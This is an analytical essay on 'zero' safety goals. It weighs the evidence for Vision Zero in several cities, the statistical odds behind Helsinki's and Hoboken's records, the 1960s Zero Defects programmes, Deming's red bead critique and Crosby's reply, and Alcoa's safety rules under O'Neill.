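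*Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (2025) estimates the effect of one part of New York's programme, its 2,000 speed cameras. The city installed them gradually, so the researchers could use records of 700,000 collisions to compare places that already had a camera with places that did not yet have one. In the first months after installation, collisions fell by an average of 5% a month and injuries by 2.5%, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Thursday's Headlines* (2025). Speeding tickets then declined too, which suggests that drivers slowed down. The comparison is better evidence than the city's own claim that speeding fell by more than 90%, which covers only the camera sites.

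### The objection to police enforcement

Some critics share the goal but object to the role of the police. Adonia Lugo, an anthropologist who studies cycling, argued in 2015 that more policing does not make streets safer for Black and Latino people who have reason to fear the police. Do Lee, who studied New York's food delivery cyclists, described how Vision Zero enforcement fell on immigrant workers riding electric bikes. Marco Conner, then at Transportation Alternatives, wrote in 2017 that traffic enforcement could be effective and fair if it focused on the most dangerous driving and relied more on cameras.

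Critics argue that ticketing pedestrians is unfair and also contradicts the theory of Vision Zero. The theory makes system designers responsible for safety, and a city that responds to a dangerous arterial road by ticketing the people who cross it shifts that responsibility back to road users.

Defenders can reply that the same communities suffer most from dangerous streets. In San Francisco, Black people made up 5% of the population but 23% of those killed in 2024, and Hispanic people made up 16% of the population but 33% of those killed. These shares are based on 43 deaths, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. The Medicaid study also found a larger benefit for Black New Yorkers, which suggests that the programme as a whole helped people its critics worry about. Informed Infrastructure's *DOT Vision Zero Report Shows Large Decline in Traffic Deaths* (2025) reports that pedestrian deaths fell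 by 34% in New York's lowest-income neighbourhoods, which received more street redesigns per mile.

Cameras address part of the objection because they fine speeding drivers without a police stop. Rutgers University's *Automated Speed Cameras Improved Road Safety in NYC* presents this as one of their advantages. But a flat fine takes a larger share of a poor household's income than a rich one's, and drivers with fake or covered number plates escape it. New York and its partner agencies have seized more than 100,000 illegal vehicles and cars with such plates since 2022. Narrowing a street slows every driver without fining anyone, so it is the better option where the city can afford it.

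### Failed, or not carried out?

Advocates often argue that Vision Zero works where cities carry it out. Streetsblog USA's *Where Cities Are Investing, Vision Zero Is Working* (2025) cites Orlando, where deaths fell by nearly 40% between 2020 and 2024, and New York. The argument is plausible, but testing it requires a measure of each city's effort that doesn't depend on its death count. No result could refute the argument if people decided which cities had carried out the policy only after seeing the deaths.

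The Los Angeles city council ordered an outside audit of its Vision Zero programme. KPMG's *Vision Zero Program Independent Evaluation* (2023), which the city released only in April 2025, found that the steering committee of the departments involved had stopped meeting in 2018. Four of the programme's accounts, including those for traffic signals and for work on dangerous corridors, had between 56% and 73% of their money unspent. Half of the 56 actions due by the end of 2020 were still incomplete three years later, according to LAist's *Lack of political will and poor coordination hamper LA goal* (2025). The city had aimed to cut traffic deaths by 20% by 2017, but they rose from about 240 in 2015 to 336 in 2023, before falling to about 303 in 2024.

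The streets that Los Angeles did treat appear to have become safer. The City Administrative Officer reports that fatal and severe crashes fell 26% on one corridor, and that fatal and severe pedestrian crashes fell 30% and 61% on two others. Officials picked these corridors for their bad crash records, so some improvement was likely even without treatment. Officials may also have chosen the best examples to present.

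Even if the treatments work as well as that, the city did too little for them to show in its total. About 6% of its 7,500 miles of streets, or 450 miles, have 65% of the severe and fatal crashes, and the city redesigned 20 of those miles. Suppose each redesign prevents 40% of such crashes and that crashes are spread evenly over the 450 miles. The effect on the whole city is then

0.40 × (20 ÷ 450) × 0.65 ≈ 1.2%

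or three or four deaths a year out of 300, when chance alone moves the total by about 17. Los Angeles also made more than 7,000 smaller changes, such as giving pedestrians a head start at traffic lights, and these may have prevented more. But its death toll says almost nothing about what would happen if a city rebuilt most of its dangerous streets. In Los Angeles, then, much of the policy was never carried out.

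San Francisco is harder for advocates to explain. It adopted the goal early, is dense and walkable, and kept up a programme for ten years, yet its average number of deaths did not change. Advocates could call this a modest success because most large cities got worse, or they could blame the lack of speed cameras. Neither reply is unreasonable, but a defender who uses both is close to accepting any result as support for the policy. New York carried out more of the policy than the other two cities and has the best record. It is also the densest large city in the country, with the fewest people driving to work, and its deaths have not fallen more than one below their 2018 level.

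Better data could separate the two explanations. Each city would publish how many miles of dangerous street it has rebuilt, and compare deaths and severe injuries there with those on similar streets still waiting to be rebuilt. Where several streets are equally dangerous, it could choose the order by lottery to avoid favoring those that have just had a bad year. If rebuilt streets did no better than the others, the measures would have failed. If they did much better but the citywide total stayed level, the city would have rebuilt too few.

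A zero goal is supposed to make governments act, so when a city adopts one and then leaves its safety money unspent, that is evidence against the goal as well as the city. The relevant test is whether cities with a zero goal rebuild dangerous streets at a higher rate per resident than similar cities without one. Studies of American adopters compare deaths and injuries, so they don't answer this question. In Los Angeles, the goal seems to have brought money and attention for about three years, until the steering committee stopped meeting.

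## Cities that recorded a year without a road death

Supporters of Vision Zero often respond to the poor results of large American cities by citing others, usually Helsinki, Oslo and Hoboken, New Jersey, as cities that have reached zero. Helsinki had no road deaths in the twelve months from July 2024, and Hoboken has gone more than nine years without one, but Oslo had one death in 2019, the year it is known for.

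### Helsinki from July 2024 to July 2025

Helsinki's last road death before its year without one was in early July 2024, according to the German broadcaster DW's *How Helsinki cut traffic deaths to zero with smart planning* (2025). Four people had already died on the city's roads that year, so the calendar year 2024 was not free of road deaths. The record applies only to the city, which has almost 690,000 people, although Euronews' *Zero deaths* (2026) credits it to the metropolitan area, which has twice as many.

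Transport for London's case study *Achieving Vision Zero* counts 2019 as the first time Helsinki met its target, because nobody died there while walking or cycling that year. But averages in the city's own accident report, *Liikenneonnettomuudet Helsingissä 2020–2022* (Utriainen, 2023), imply that three other road users died in 2019. The city had aimed for fewer than four deaths in 2020, but eight people died that year, followed by six in 2021 and five in 2022.

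Helsinki officials stress speed limits more than any other measure. Fifty years ago most of the city's streets had a limit of 50 km/h, and now more than half have a limit of 30, according to The Optimist Daily. In 2019 the city decided to make 30 km/h the general limit, according to TfL, and BGNES's *City without road fatalities* dates the new limits in the centre and residential areas to 2021. The city also added 70 speed cameras. It narrowed roads and planted trees beside them to make drivers more cautious, according to The Week's *Helsinki's year of zero road fatalities*. Residents make nearly half of their trips on foot and use public transport heavily, according to ETSC's *Helsinki urban study visit on traffic calming and redesign 2026*.

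These measures probably made the city safer, but their timing doesn't closely match the year without a death. Most of the lower speed limits were in force by 2021, yet people kept dying at a rate of five or six a year. Four died in the six months before the year without a death began. Helsinki's death rate had fallen by more than half in the 1990s, before Finland had a zero goal, from 4.8 per 100,000 people a year in 1990–1994 to 2.1 in 1995–1999. The rate was about 1.0 in 2020–2022, much the same as in the previous five years.

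In July 2026 Euronews was still presenting Helsinki as a world model because of its one year without a road death. The city plans to ban private cars from busy streets around the central railway station from 2030, according to Nasha Niva. Road deaths across Finland have hardly changed. Statistics Finland's *Tieliikenteessä kuoli 14 ihmistä lokakuussa 2026* (2026) counts 151 in the first ten months of 2026, seven fewer than a year earlier, but doesn't give a separate figure for Helsinki. The city's toll since July 2025 matters more for judging its record, because a second year at or near zero would be much harder to attribute to luck.

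### Oslo's single death in 2019

DW lists Oslo among the cities that have had a year without road deaths, but the British highways institution CIHT reports that a man died there in 2019 when his vehicle hit a fence. No pedestrians or cyclists died there that year. ITF's *Monitoring Progress in Urban Road Safety* (2020) makes only this narrower claim about Oslo and Helsinki, and later accounts seem to have shortened it to "zero deaths".

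Oslo had gone further than most cities in restricting cars. It raised fees for driving into the centre and parking there, and replaced 700 parking spaces with bike lanes and small parks, according to Smart Cities Connect. It also created car-free "heart zones" around primary schools. In an interview that CarAdvice quotes, the city's governing mayor also listed lower speed limits, more speed bumps and the closure of some streets to cars.

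Much of the improvement came before these policies. Oslo had 41 road deaths in 1975, 27 in 1985 and 18 in 1990, according to Bicycling's *Oslo Just Proved Vision Zero Is Possible*, so more than half of the decline came before Norway adopted Vision Zero. Deaths in the city rose again after 2019, averaging four a year in 2020–2022 by Utriainen's count. Norway's national death rate was almost the same in 2025 as in 2019.

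### Hoboken's nine years

Hoboken's last road death was on 17 January 2017, according to New Jersey 101.5, whose count includes people in cars as well as pedestrians and cyclists. City-Data's *Fatal car crashes and road traffic accidents in Hoboken, New Jersey* lists a crash on 3 January that killed a pedestrian. The two dates are consistent if the victim died two weeks after the crash. The City of Hoboken (2024) announced seven years without a road death in January 2024, and *In New Jersey, Mayors Show How Quickly We Can Slow Down Drivers* (Andersen, 2026) reports nine years as of June 2026.

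The city relied on many small, cheap changes. It cleared parked cars from corners, painted more visible crossings and built more than 40 kerb extensions, which shorten the distance pedestrians must cross and make drivers turn more slowly. Bloomberg's *The New Jersey mayor with a plan to end traffic deaths* reports that nearly half of the roads now have bike lanes and that the citywide speed limit fell to 20 mph (32 km/h) in 2022. Cameras monitor the bus and bike lanes.

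Ravi Bhalla, who became mayor of Hoboken in 2018, made street safety a priority after a driver killed an 89-year-old woman on a crossing in 2015, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *This New Jersey city achieved zero traffic deaths*. He signed the order adopting Vision Zero in August 2019, as the City of Hoboken (2021) records, when the city had already gone two and a half years without a road death. The council adopted the action plan two years later. Bhalla has nonetheless called the city's nine years without a road death "all the proof you need that Vision Zero works", in a release published by Insider NJ.

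Hoboken's new mayor, Emily Jabbour, signed an order in March 2026 recommitting the city to having no traffic deaths or injuries by 2030. *Jersey City & Hoboken renew Vision Zero commitments to eliminate traffic deaths* (Heinis, 2026) reports that she also re-established the city's task force and gave neighbouring Jersey City a seat on it.

### How much could be luck

If a city's expected number of deaths in a period is λ, the chance of recording none is e^(−λ). For Oslo, the table gives the chance of one death or none, which is (1 + λ)e^(−λ). The value of λ comes from each city's record for 2020–2022 in Helsinki and Oslo, and for 2007–2016 in Hoboken, for which City-Data lists seven deaths.

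| | Record | Deaths expected | Chance of a record this good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | None in 12 months | 6.3 | 0.2% |
| Oslo | One in 2019 | 4 | 9% |
| Hoboken | None in nine years | 6.3 | 0.2% |

Chance is enough to explain Oslo's year. A city that steadily averages four deaths a year has a 62% chance of at least one year in a decade with no more than one death. The Helsinki and Hoboken records are harder to explain by luck alone. They are equally strong evidence, because the number of deaths expected in Hoboken over nine years is about the same as in Helsinki over one.

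How impressive Hoboken's record is depends heavily on how many deaths would be expected there, and people who describe the record often choose a number that is too high. KNSI's *The city where traffic fatalities vanished* says an American city of 60,000 would typically have six to eight deaths a year. A fairer comparison is a rate of 2.8 per 100,000 people, which is close to the rates in New York and Jersey City and implies 1.7 deaths a year. But Hoboken was already safer than that. The NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center counts three deaths in 2014–2018, or 0.6 a year, close to City-Data's 0.7.

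| Deaths expected in Hoboken each year | Chance of one clean year | Chance of nine in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (typical American city of its size) | 0.2% | Practically none |
| 1.7 (about the rate in New York and Jersey City) | 19% | 1 in 3.7 million |
| 0.7 (Hoboken, 2007–2016) | 50% | 1 in 545 |
| 0.6 (Hoboken, 2014–2018) | 55% | 1 in 220 |

At 1.7 deaths a year, the chance of even eight consecutive years without a road death would have been only about one in 700,000. Hoboken's actual earlier rate gave any single year about an even chance of passing without one.

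One in 545 is still a small chance. If safer streets had halved the risk, the chance of nine years without a death would have been 4%, about 23 times as high, so the run is good evidence that the risk fell. Helsinki's year is good evidence of a fall there too. But both calculations assume that the city and period were chosen in advance, whereas people noticed these records because there were no deaths.

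This kind of hindsight makes a large difference to the odds. At 6.3 deaths a year, Helsinki would have about 63 deaths over ten years, each with a 0.2% chance of being followed by more than a year without another. The chance of at least one such gap in the decade is about 11%. For Hoboken, the odds depend on how many similar places could have become the famous example. If 100 American towns each had an expected 0.7 deaths a year, there would be a 17% chance that at least one of them went the same nine years without a death.

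Judging cities by whether they had a year without a road death can miss the safest one. Stockholm had 5.1 road deaths per million people a year in 2020–2022, the lowest rate of the four Nordic capitals in Utriainen's comparison. Oslo had 5.7, Helsinki 9.6 and Copenhagen 9.9. On these figures, Stockholm was a better model for other cities than Helsinki.

### Serious injuries

None of the three cities has eliminated serious injuries. At least 20 people were seriously injured in Helsinki in 2019, and the city's target for 2030 is no more than ten. The true number for 2019 is higher, because Finnish statisticians can assign a serious injury to a city only if the police investigated the crash, and they don't know where about half of the serious injuries nationwide happened.

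The number of people killed or injured on Helsinki's roads fell by 66% between 2000 and 2022, from 883 to 299. (BGNES repeats a claim that the number of victims fell to 14 in 2023, which can't refer to everyone who was hurt.) But the year without a death had about as many injury accidents as the years before it. The Optimist Daily reports 277, compared with an average of 271 in 2020–2022, when the pandemic kept some people at home. About one injury accident in 43 was fatal in those three years. At that ratio, 277 accidents would have caused six or seven deaths. Lower speeds may have made the crashes less severe, but luck probably explains much of the drop to zero deaths.

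TfL's comparison of Helsinki with London is misleading on this point. It gives London a 2023 rate of 4.1 people killed or seriously injured per 100,000, against 3.1 for Helsinki. But the London totals it quotes, 95 killed and 3,615 seriously injured in a city of about nine million, work out to roughly 41 per 100,000. Injuries missing from the Finnish count must explain some of that much larger gap.

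Hoboken reports that serious injuries fell by 62% from 2022 to 2023 and that crashes with injuries fell by 18%. In a place this small, the 62% drop may represent only a handful of people. A fall from 13 to 5 would be 62%, for example, and chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in twenty. Safety advocates quoted by Smart Cities Dive pointed out that serious injuries remained a problem in Oslo even in 2019.

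### Small, dense and slow

All three cities had advantages that their safety programmes did not create. Hoboken covers about one square mile, and its streets date from before the Second World War, so drivers rarely have room to go fast. Its transport director told Streetsblog SF (2022) that Hoboken had not needed radical changes to its streets and that other cities would need far more extensive and expensive ones. The count also covers only crashes within the city, so it leaves out residents who die on highways elsewhere.

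Jersey City, which borders Hoboken, has had a Vision Zero policy for seven years, about as long as Hoboken has. More than half of its residents commute by public transport, on foot or by bicycle, yet it still averages nine deaths and 40 serious injuries a year among 300,000 people. At that rate, Hoboken would have nearly two deaths a year. Santa Cruz, a Californian city about as large as Hoboken, already uses many of the same measures, according to the Center for Health Journalism, but has not had the same success. The measures may still help, but these comparisons show that they are unlikely to account for all of Hoboken's record.

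In 2020–2022 Finland's road death rate was about four times Helsinki's, although the cars, the driving licences and the national zero goal were the same. Most of the country has longer trips and faster roads than Helsinki. Portland, Oregon, has roughly as many people as Oslo and has also pursued Vision Zero for years, but 39 people died on its roads in 2025, according to *Can Portland eliminate traffic deaths?* (Martinez, 2026). More than 60 American cities have adopted the goal, and advocates often cite Hoboken as proof that it works.

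A large city might still have road deaths even if its roads were as safe as Hoboken's. By the rule of three, Hoboken's nine years without a road death exclude only rates above about one death every three years. New York has about 140 times as many people, so at the same rate per person it would have about 47 road deaths a year, less than a quarter of its toll in 2025.

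## The Zero Defects movement of the 1960s and Deming's criticism

American missile makers adopted a zero goal 35 years before the Swedish parliament did. In 1961 the Martin Company's plant in Orlando, Florida, was working on the Pershing, a ballistic missile for the US Army. According to *Zero Defects*, a history by the company's successor, Lockheed Martin, aircraft manufacturers in the Second World War let minor defects through to speed up production, because mechanics could repair them during routine maintenance. A rocket flies only once, so mechanics could not repair its defects between flights.

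Buyers usually set an acceptable quality level, the share of defective items they would tolerate in a delivery. The Orlando plant set out to cut the Pershing missile's defects to half that level within six months. In 1962 the Army asked for the missile a month ahead of the contract date. The plant met the new date with no faults in the hardware or the documents, and had the missile working within a day of starting to set it up. Its managers concluded that insisting on perfection, which they had never done before, had been enough to achieve it. The delivery is weak evidence for this, because the plant had put all its resources into it and could not do so every time.

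Philip Crosby, the quality control manager on the Pershing missile, usually gets the credit for the idea, but James Halpin, Martin's director of quality, credited a small group of employees. Halpin's 1966 handbook, *Zero Defects*, turned their work into a method other companies could copy. An engineering paper, *Development and Control of the Pershing Quality Program*, gives the main lesson as "people will perform to the tolerance level of management".

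The Army Missile Command took up the idea, and early in 1964 an assistant secretary of defense recommended it to the armed services. The Department of Defense's *A Guide to Zero Defects* (1965) explained how to run a programme. The department wanted programmes to be voluntary and did not intend to require them in contracts, but companies that depended on defence orders had a good reason to adopt them.

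The Army, Navy and Air Force all had programmes, as did thousands of their suppliers, according to Quality Magazine. There was also an American Society for Zero Defects. An article in Quality Digest says almost every major company had a programme, but its author works as a Zero Defects consultant. Neither article gives an exact count.

### Pledge cards, launch days and error reports

The department defined Zero Defects as a motivational approach to eliminating defects caused by human error. A company began by appointing an administrator, who looked for its own departments and products where defects cost most and set numerical goals for them. These first goals were above zero because the department wanted them to be attainable. It called them steps towards the ultimate goal, much like Sweden's interim targets for road deaths.

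Posters and lessons then reminded workers what their products were for. One poster from the Orlando plant compared pulling a parachute's ripcord with pushing a launch button, since lives depend on both (Orlando Memory, *Zero Defects Graphics From The Martin Marietta Orlando Presentations Department, circa 1960s*, 2015). The department suggested revealing part of the idea each day but keeping its name secret until the program's launch.

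On launch day the company held a rally, with speeches by executives, union leaders, customers and public figures. Workers could sign a pledge card that had the philosophy on one side and a promise to strive for zero defects on the other. Everyone who signed received a pin. Signing was voluntary, though refusing in front of a supervisor can't have been easy.

General Electric contributed the most practical element, error-cause removal. A worker filled in a form naming anything that caused or might cause mistakes, without having to suggest a remedy. The supervisor investigated and, if the problem was too big to fix locally, passed it to the administrator. The worker then received an answer, with reasons if management decided to do nothing. By the department's estimate, supervisors could fix 90% of the problems themselves. Nearly all the rest needed only a new procedure or a small alteration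 to the building.

In one of the department's examples, a man who replaced fluorescent tubes carried his ladder on top of a cart full of tubes and sometimes broke a few. He asked for hooks on the side of the cart to hang the ladder from, and fewer tubes broke. In another example, a sheet-metal worker reported spoiling large sheets because the machine stood too close to a wall. The supervisor found that the lack of space was also dangerous. The company moved the large sheets to other machines until it could move the wall.

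Companies rewarded careful workers with praise instead of money. *An Analysis of Zero Defects Programs and Employee Motivation* (Miller, 1970) lists lunches with executives, letters of commendation sent to workers' homes, and trips to see the product in use. Halpin argued that a bonus for doing the job correctly would imply that management had not expected correct work. Unions generally supported Zero Defects programmes. Wise Stone, an assistant director at the United Auto Workers, thought the programmes succeeded partly because companies praised good work in public and did not harass people for their mistakes.

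### Large early gains and a short life

Miller, whose study was a business school thesis, collected results that organisations had published.

| | Reported result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Company | 54% fewer defects, $1.65 million saved | First two years |
| Autonetics | Class A defects down 88%, class B 92%, class C 8% | First year |
| Lockheed | 41% fewer design errors, 47% fewer in shipping and receiving | Not given |
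| Westinghouse Defense and Space Center | $192,000 saved | Six months |
| A naval shipyard | 13.2 errors a week, down from 43.8 | Before and after |

Some of these falls are too large to be chance. The weekly count at a shipyard that averages 43.8 errors typically varies by about seven, far less than a drop to 13.2. Workers may have made fewer errors, or they may have recorded fewer of them, especially in organisations that gave a trophy to the group with the best figures. The department also told administrators to start in the areas where defects cost the most. Some of those areas had probably had a bad spell and would have improved anyway.

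The Autonetics figures are also puzzling because class C defects should have fallen a good deal too if the company's workers had simply become more careful. It seems more likely that engineers fixed particular problems or inspectors changed how they classified faults. Miller also wanted to know whether error rates stayed low in later years, but nobody had published the relevant figures.

Surveys of employees found that many liked the programmes. At one company, 66% of respondents thought Zero Defects was worth a great deal and 9% thought it was worth little. Goodyear Aerospace asked 25 men in each of five departments to rate its programme from 0 to 10. Production workers gave it 6.4 on average, engineers 4.6 and researchers 2.6. Half of the men said it had not changed how they did their jobs, because they had always tried to do their best. People may overstate their own effort in such surveys,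 but if these men were right, a campaign for greater effort could do little to improve their work.

Zero Defects lost popularity in the United States during the 1970s. Quality Digest blames competition from later programmes, but two of those it names, the Baldrige quality award and the ISO 9001 standard, date from 1987, too late to have caused the decline. The department had offered a better explanation in 1965, when it warned that a programme is harder to sustain than to start because people lose interest once it is no longer new.

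According to Quality Magazine, many companies "just put up posters" without understanding the method. Advocates of Vision Zero make a similar argument about American cities, and both arguments are equally hard to test. Zero Defects lasted longer in Japan, where the Japanese Management Association had recently celebrated 20 years of the standard when The Christian Science Monitor's *He thought he was wrong once, but he was mistaken* appeared in 1987.

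### Deming's tenth point

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who had taught quality control in Japan, thought that such campaigns were aimed at the wrong people. The tenth of his 14 points for managers, in *Out of the Crisis* (1986), tells them to eliminate slogans, exhortations and targets that ask the workforce for zero defects. Deming argued that these "only create adversarial relationships", because most causes of low quality lie in the system and workers have no power to change them (quoted in Hunter, *Eliminate Slogans, Exhortations and Targets*).

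Deming estimated from experience that 94% of problems came from the system. His argument resembles Vision Zero's case for holding system designers responsible for road deaths.

The Defense Department's experience partly supported Deming. It reported in 1965 that the most impressive and lasting gains had come from error-cause removal, and that most of the causes workers identified lay in tools, facilities and procedures that management controlled. The procedure asked workers for exactly that kind of cause, however, which weakens the second finding. In the preface to the department's *Zero Defects* (1968), the editor still traced most defects to "dispirited persons who wearily go about their appointed duties", though he included people in executive suites among them.

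Deming also objected to numerical targets, because people whose jobs depend on meeting a target will probably meet it even if they have to destroy the enterprise. Hunter repeats a milder example from the consultant Peter Scholtes, in which a vice president of human resources who had to reduce staff turnover lowered the reported figure by changing the formula for calculating it.

Slogans still hang on factory walls, according to IndustryWeek's *Breaking Down Dr. Deming's 'Biggest Pet Peeve'* (2026), and many building sites display zero-harm versions. Hunter, who writes for the institute that promotes Deming's ideas, thinks most slogans do little damage because everyone ignores them, but that they do harm when managers use them to blame people for poor results. Hunter accepts that a slogan can help if it expresses an aim that people across the organisation use to make decisions, which is roughly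 what Vision Zero's founders wanted.

### Common and special causes

Deming's objection depends on a distinction between two types of cause for variation in results. Common causes, such as dim lighting, worn machines and uneven raw materials, belong to the process and affect everyone who works in it. They produce steady day-to-day variation that only management can reduce, by changing the process. Special causes, such as a broken tool or an untrained new worker, fall outside the usual pattern, and the remedy is to find each one and deal with it directly.

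A control chart helps managers tell special causes of variation from common ones. It plots each result against two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the average. A result outside the limits suggests a special cause, while one inside them is no reason to single anyone out. Most people can use such a chart without any formula, according to the Deming Institute's *Lessons From the Red Bead Experiment with Dr. Deming*.

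Deming demonstrated the point in seminars with a box of 4,000 wooden beads, 800 of them red. Six volunteers played workers who had to produce white beads. Each in turn dipped a paddle with 50 holes into the box, and inspectors counted the red beads on it as defects. Deming played the manager, demanded 50 white beads from everyone and blamed the workers for the red ones. The workers had to follow a fixed procedure and could not suggest improvements.

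If each of the n = 50 beads has a chance p = 0.2 of being red, then:

average = np = 50 × 0.2 = 10

standard deviation = √(np(1 − p)) = √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8) = √8 ≈ 2.8

control limits = 10 ± 3√8, or about 1.5 and 18.5

A worker can therefore draw from 2 to 18 red beads without giving the manager a reason to look for a special cause. The accounting professor James Martin reproduces the results of a February 1985 seminar in Massachusetts.

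| Red beads | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 14 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 43 |
| Pat | 17 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 35 |
| Bob | 11 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 31 |
| Steve | 8 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 31 |
| Horst | 12 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 43 |
| Dave | 9 | 11 | 7 | 10 | 37 |
| All six | 71 | 51 | 50 | 48 | 220 |

All 24 results lie within the limits. Dick and Horst each drew 12 more red beads than Bob or Steve. Six equally good workers would differ by at least this much about 43% of the time, yet a manager might promote Bob and Steve and dismiss Dick and Horst.

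The table also shows how a manager could come to believe that exhortation works. Pat drew 17 red beads on the first day and 5 on the second, so a reprimand in between would have seemed effective. The team's total fell from 71 on the first day to an average of just under 50 on the remaining days, a drop of 30%. If the company had held a Zero Defects rally on the first evening, managers would have credited it with the drop. Daily totals this uneven arise by chance only about one time in twenty, but the workers could not have produced them by trying harder.

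No amount of effort would get these workers to zero red beads either. The chance of drawing 50 white beads is 0.8^50, or about one in 70,000. If management found a supplier whose beads were only 1% red, that chance would rise to 61% (0.99^50). Zero red beads would then be the most common result, though the workers would be doing the same thing as before.

Deming warned against taking the average of 10 for granted. Red and white beads differ slightly in size and weight, and no two paddles are identical. The four paddles he used over the years averaged 11.3, 9.6, 9.2 and 9.4 red beads. With the first paddle, the upper limit rises to about 20, so a manager who relied on the textbook limit of 18.5 could blame someone for an ordinary result. *Deming's red bead experiment and mechanical sampling* (Edwards, 1998) works out how to calculate limits for sampling with a paddle instead of random numbers.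 For the 1985 results, limits based on the observed average of 9.2 run from about 1.0 to 17.4, which still includes Pat's 17.

The experiment illustrates Deming's argument but can't prove it, because Deming designed it so that effort makes no difference. In a real factory, a welder who takes care can make fewer defects than one who hurries. Control limits this wide can also hide real differences between people. Someone whose true average was 13 red beads instead of 10 would stay below the upper limit on about 24 days out of 25, so a manager would need many days of results to notice the difference.

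Carelessness can also be a common cause in Deming's sense. If everyone in a factory lets small faults through because management tolerates them, that tolerance is part of the system, and management can change it.

### Crosby's reply

Crosby defended Zero Defects and denied that it was a motivation campaign. He told The Christian Science Monitor that it starts with top managers and covers every part of the business, from accounting to design. "The workers are just doing what management wants them to do," he said. He argued that people will produce defects if managers set an acceptable level of defects.

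Crosby listed four principles in an interview with Cabanis-Brewin, *I'm the guru who was wrong* (1997). Quality means meeting the stated requirements, and companies achieve it through prevention. The performance standard is zero defects, and the measure of success is what it costs the company when work fails to meet the requirements, for example in scrap and repairs. Under this definition, zero defects requires a product to meet its specification every time, but not to be perfect.

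This account fits Crosby's later books better than the programmes of the 1960s. The Defense Department called Zero Defects motivational in its first definition, and Gray's *Product Quality Through Zero Defects* (1966) included "intense employee indoctrination" among the conditions for success. Crosby's own 14-step programme, published in 1979, still had posters, speeches and a Zero Defects Day. By 1984 he had moved closer to Deming. According to *Philip B. Crosby*, UMass Lowell's course notes on his book *Quality Without Tears*, one reason he gives for the failure of quality efforts is that companies direct all the effort at the lower levels of the organisation.

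Deming's tenth point is a good criticism of the pledge cards and rallies, but it does not apply to much of what Crosby taught in the 1980s. By then both men held management responsible for most defects, and neither thought that telling workers to try harder would prevent them.

Crosby and Deming still disagreed about statistics. Crosby complained that "there's no zero in statistics", so people trained in it assume that some products must be bad. He also told Cabanis-Brewin that there are no systems, only individual people getting things done, which contradicts the basis of Deming's method. In practice they disagreed less, since the course notes list statistical tools among the ways to understand a production process.

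Deming's argument is stronger, because a manager who doesn't know how much a process varies can't tell whether a change has improved it. Crosby offered a faultless restaurant lunch as proof that zero defects is possible, but even if a restaurant spoils one meal in ten, the other nine will be good. His clients reported large savings, including $7.5 million over two years at the toymaker Mattel, but these are before-and-after figures like those of the 1960s.

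Crosby also believed that people with proper training, information and support do not make mistakes. Vision Zero assumes that they still do. A factory has more ways to prevent errors than a road authority does, but better training might not have saved the tubes, because the tube replacer with the ladder needed hooks on his cart.

Crosby's case for the standard itself is stronger. A company that accepts 1% defects has little reason to look for their causes once it reaches that rate. In the bead factory, both men would have wanted management to get rid of the red beads. Crosby would have announced that standard at the start, while Deming would first have studied how the box and the paddle produced the defects. Neither man's evidence can show whether announcing a goal before anyone knows how to reach it speeds up the search for a method. Answering that requires experiments on goal-setting.

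## Alcoa and DuPont

In October 1987 Paul O'Neill, the new chief executive of the American aluminium producer Alcoa, told a room of investors that he intended "to go for zero injuries". Popular retellings, such as Rodd Wagner's, dwell on the surprise of an audience that expected to hear about revenue and debt. *How Paul O'Neill Fought For Safety At Alcoa* (Burkus, 2020) adds that investors were phoning in sell orders within minutes. O'Neill did not yet know how Alcoa would get to zero, and in a later speech he called it a journey of discovery, according to ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety*. He had first studied the chemical company DuPont, which had its own zero goal and sold its safety methods to other firms. Advocates of zero harm cite these two companies most often.

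### O'Neill's rules

Alcoa was already safer than most companies. O'Neill put it in the top 20% or so in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Paul H. O'Neill, MPA* (2017). In Carnegie Council's *The Power of Safety* (2012), Bill O'Rourke, a former head of safety at Alcoa, says the company appointed its first safety chief in the 1970s, then issued a policy signed by its 12 top officers, then trained everyone. By his account, safety improved little after any of these steps.

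O'Neill required plant managers to phone him within 24 hours of any injury that kept someone away from work the next day, and to explain who was hurt, why, and what the plant had done about it. They could not leave the call to the safety staff. When O'Neill found that his other senior managers had not heard about a recent injury, he added them to the call list too.

EHS Today's *NSC 2013* (2013) describes the computer system that followed. Plants posted each injury, its causes and the remedy within a day, so that a plant in Hungary could learn from an accident in Iowa. The posts named the injured person, because O'Neill thought that managers react differently to a name than to a rate. Alcoa's lawyers expected lawsuits, but O'Neill offered to pay any damages himself. He says there were no lawsuits in his 13 years at Alcoa.

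The records also pointed to causes that individual workers could not control. Yale medical researchers found that people who worked more than 16 hours a day or 60 hours a week were hurt 30% more often, which gave Alcoa a reason to require senior managers' approval for long overtime.

O'Neill refused to have a safety budget. Managers had to fix a hazard as soon as anyone identified it, and he would work out how to pay. He gave his home phone number to workers at a plant in Tennessee. A few weeks later one of them called late at night to say that part of a conveyor had broken and that the crew was carrying 600-pound (270 kg) ingots by hand. O'Neill rang the plant manager, who called back at about 4 am to say that the conveyor was working.

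Safety audits gained the same standing as financial ones. A manager who failed an audit had to explain it to the board of directors. O'Rourke says a manager who failed a second time was replaced.

O'Neill also publicly fired the president of Alcoa's most profitable business unit. Carbon monoxide had overcome about 170 people at one of the unit's plants in Mexico, and the president had concealed how serious it was. When a Benedictine nun raised the matter at the annual shareholders' meeting, O'Neill told her it could not be true, because he would have heard about it within 24 hours. He sent a team to investigate, which found that she was right. The dismissal shows that he meant what he said about reporting, but his 24-hour system had failed to alert him to the incident before an outsider did.

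### Fewer lost workdays, continuing deaths

These accounts mostly use the lost-workday rate, which is the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers that keep someone off work for at least a day. The table's 1987 figures are O'Neill's, from Occupational Health & Safety's *'Zero is the Right Answer,' O'Neill Declares* (2013). The 1992 figure is calculated from Alcoa's statement that its rate had fallen by 85% since then, to 0.121. The rest come from a chart that Alcoa published.

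| | Alcoa | US average |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1.86 | 5.0 (all workplaces) |
| 1992 | about 0.8 | – |
| 2000 | 0.18 | 2.0 (manufacturing) |
| 2001 | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| 2002 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| 2003 | 0.12 | 1.6 |
| 2004 | 0.09 | – |

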